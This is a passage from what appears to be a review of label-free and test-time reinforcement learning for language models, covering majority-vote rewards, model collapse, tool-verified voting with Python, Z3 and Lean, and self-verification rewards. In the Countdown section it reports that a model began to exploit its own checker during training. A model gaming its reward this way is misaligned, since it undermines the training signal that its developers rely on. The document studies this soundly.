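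The monitor raised no alarm on ordinary ImageNet images or on satellite images from later years, where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. With the heaviest Gaussian noise, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method in the main comparison. Schirmer and colleagues also made Tent collapse with a very high learning rate, and the alarm came soon after the network began to put every image in one class. The monitor failed under severe shifts with methods such as T3A that adapt only the final layer. In those cases, each image's distance from the nearest class prototype worked better than uncertainty.

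The assumption held in nearly all the experiments, but checking it requires labels for the new images. An alarm also doesn't mean that adaptation caused the errors. As noise gradually increased, Tent's error crossed the limit later than the unadapted network's, so turning Tent off at the alarm could have lowered accuracy.

### Model Collapse Step

For language models, He and colleagues use the model collapse step to predict gains from training with gold labels. This is the step at which fewer than 1% of majority-vote rewards are correct. Reward accuracy falls that low only when nearly all responses agree on wrong answers.

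He and colleagues updated the model after each problem instead of once per batch to make collapse happen quickly. Seven OLMo, Llama and Qwen models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, 662 in total. They estimated that these runs used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models with gold labels, hence the 5.6-fold saving. Both totals assume about 7,000 tokens per response. On AIME 2024, the collapse step predicted the gains from gold labels better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. However, seven models and a 30-problem test are limited evidence.

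Measuring the collapse step requires gold labels, even though the training doesn't. This matters little to someone choosing a model for training with gold labels, since they must already have them. But a system without gold labels can't use the collapse step as a warning.

The majority-vote reward can't simply replace it. In the runs on 32 problems, the reward rose close to 1 while accuracy on those problems stayed high, so near-complete agreement does not by itself indicate collapse.

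### Giving checked answers more votes

All these measurements can at best show that something is wrong. Correcting a wrong majority requires information that the vote doesn't contain. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, get this information by running code. Their method, T³RL, adds a check to TTRL:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a problem.
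2. A second language model turns the calculations in each response into a short Python program.
3. A Python interpreter runs the program, and the response passes if the output matches its answer.
4. Each passing response gets ω votes, where ω is usually 5, and every other response gets one.
5. The answer with the most votes becomes the label, and training continues as in TTRL.

Suppose a response that passes the check counts as five votes and one that fails counts as one. If nine responses give a wrong answer and one of them passes, while four give the correct answer and three of them pass, the wrong answer gets 8 + 5 = 13 votes and the correct one gets 1 + 15 = 16, so the check overturns the majority. In the earlier example of the remainder of −11213141 divided by 18, where the most common answer was wrong, one line of Python gives the correct answer, 13. Code is less likely to help if the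 response is based on a misreading of the problem, because the program may repeat the misreading.

T³RL beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks. The gains were 0.6 to 5.0 points on AIME 2024, 2.0 to 3.0 on AMC and 1.1 to 2.2 on MATH-500. Many of these gains are small compared with the variation between runs, and Liao and colleagues took some of the TTRL scores from the original paper instead of rerunning the method.

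They also compared training to voting alone. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using 16 responses per question for voting and one for the trained models.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no training | 19.2 | 49.4 | 65.0 |
| TTRL, single answer | 15.8 | 48.9 | 73.0 |
| Tool-verified vote, no training | 20.8 | 51.5 | 65.5 |
| T³RL, single answer | 20.8 | 50.9 | 74.6 |

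On AIME 2024 and AMC, the tool-verified vote alone did as well as T³RL, which adds training. Training mainly reduced token use, since the tool-verified vote used 59 times as many tokens per question. On MATH-500, training added about nine points, which fits the earlier evidence that learning on one problem can improve answers to others.

The checker judged only 73% to 75% of responses correctly. Giving extra votes to the responses that passed worked better than counting only those responses. A checker with 0.5 billion parameters could make the labels less stable than those from plain voting.

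Running the code also accounts for only part of the gain. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.8% with TTRL, 18.3% when the second model judged the responses without running code, and 20.8% with the full method. It scored only 16.7% when it checked its own responses with code. For Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-checking kept most of the gain.

The improvement was much larger when the tool could check the whole answer. In knights-and-knaves puzzles, some characters always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver must work out which is which. Liao and colleagues had the checker translate each puzzle and proposed solution into logical constraints for Z3, a program that tests whether constraints can all be true together. A small Qwen model scored 52.1% at the start, 48.6% with TTRL and 78.5% with T³RL. These puzzles had only two characters, so they were easier to translate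 than most real problems would be.

### Proof checkers and running programs

A proof checker gives stronger evidence than a short calculation. *JURY-RL* (2026) takes the majority answer as its candidate and rewards the responses that gave it only if the proof checker Lean accepts a proof of that answer. If the result is inconclusive, the method ignores the majority and uses a fallback reward that averages zero across the responses. Training was more stable than with other label-free methods, and the results were about as good as with gold labels. Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the original question, so a faulty translation could still lead to a reward for a wrong answer.

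Running code does not always provide this kind of outside evidence. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) points out that programs with very different text can do the same thing, so a vote on programs has to compare their behavior. Running the programs makes that comparison possible, but if most of them are based on the same misreading of the task, the vote will still favor the wrong outputs. Tests with known outputs would catch the error, but those outputs are a form of gold label.

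Some tasks contain everything needed to check an answer. One example, from He and colleagues, is integration, where finding a formula is hard but a program can check a proposed one numerically at a few points.

### What computed the reward on Countdown

Solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, are also easy to check. The solver must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. With 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 43, one solution is 5 × 8 + 3. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 of these puzzles. They present the result as evidence for external rewards, which do not depend on the model's internal state.

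But the model's own verdict appears to have been the reward. After writing an expression, the model received a second prompt that asked it to check the numbers, the operators and the result, and to answer True or False. Although the paper mentions a program "for reward score computation", He and colleagues call the model's verdict the proxy reward used during training. They also report that its agreement with the program fell around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checker, before recovering to above 50%. If the program had supplied the reward, the agreement would have been 100% throughout. The program's score was the reward only in a separate comparison run.

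Self-verification is therefore an intrinsic reward by the definition used here. It still worked better for both models than a confidence reward based on average log-probability, and true accuracy kept rising. He et al. did not compare it with majority voting. The experiment suggests that a model can learn from its own judgments when checking an answer is much easier than solving the problem, but it does not suggest that the reward was independent of the model.

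Results depended on the wording of the checking prompt. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two prompts, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both and rose from just above 60% to over 80%. In *RLSR* (2025), an earlier Countdown experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the rewards the model gave itself diverged from the true score under weaker prompts but followed it closely under the most robust one. The researchers had revised that prompt so that the model accepted fewer wrong expressions. Counting these errors presumably required a correct checker, so the prompt probably contained outside information.

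### Three kinds of remedy

Resets, early stopping and drift penalties protect against drift and collapse by limiting how far the model can change, although the penalty that He and colleagues tried delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why such protection matters more with many problems. When problems share parameters, a small push toward one common answer can reinforce itself across all of them. In Ding's model, the number of problems needed for collapse is roughly proportional to 1/λ², where λ is how strongly the problems are connected. In a small transformer, removing the shared direction of change prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back.

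*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) sets a more specific limit by blocking updates from the answer tokens while keeping the majority-vote reward. Training then acts on the reasoning, and the paper offers a proof that this prevents collapse to one shared answer. None of these limits can correct a majority that was wrong from the start.

Limits also work better before collapse than after it. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 multiple-choice questions with a bonus for exploring other answers. Some settings that prevented collapse in a fresh model did not reverse it in a model that had already collapsed. Restoring an earlier checkpoint is therefore safer than adding a bonus after collapse.

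*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* recommends using labels from the current model and a varied supply of new prompts, because both help errors cancel. This addresses outdated votes and errors that build up when the same problem returns. But it can conflict with the need to limit change, since models collapsed in longer runs when given a steady supply of new problems. Refreshing labels and prompts also does little about shared misconceptions.

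Only outside evidence can distinguish a confident wrong majority answer from a confident right one, but it doesn't have to cover every problem. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) adds gold labels for selected prompts and finds that this greatly reduces collapse when the selection favors prompts whose majority answer is wrong. That selection method, called "Oracle", seems to be a best case, since a real system would not know which majority answers were wrong.

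### Tasks with no cheap check

Legal advice, medical explanations and essays have no equivalent of Z3 or Lean. For open-ended instructions, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, use a second model and reward each response by its average log-probability under that model:

reward = (1/T) Σ log q(yₜ | earlier tokens),

where q is the second model's probability and T is the number of tokens. The second model stays separate from the one in training, so the trained model can't raise its reward just by agreeing with itself. But the reward measures how predictable a response is to another model, which is not the same as whether it is true. Two models that learned from similar text may share a misconception, and an average over tokens may favor predictable padding, as it did when models were rewarded for their own average log-probability.

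The most dependable option for such tasks is to have people judge a small random sample of responses during training. With 200 judgments and a true accuracy of 70%, the estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points. That is precise enough to detect a collapse in accuracy, but not a 2-point decline. Detecting subtler errors, such as a misconception that affects only one kind of medical question, would require enough questions of that kind in the sample and judges who know the correct answers.
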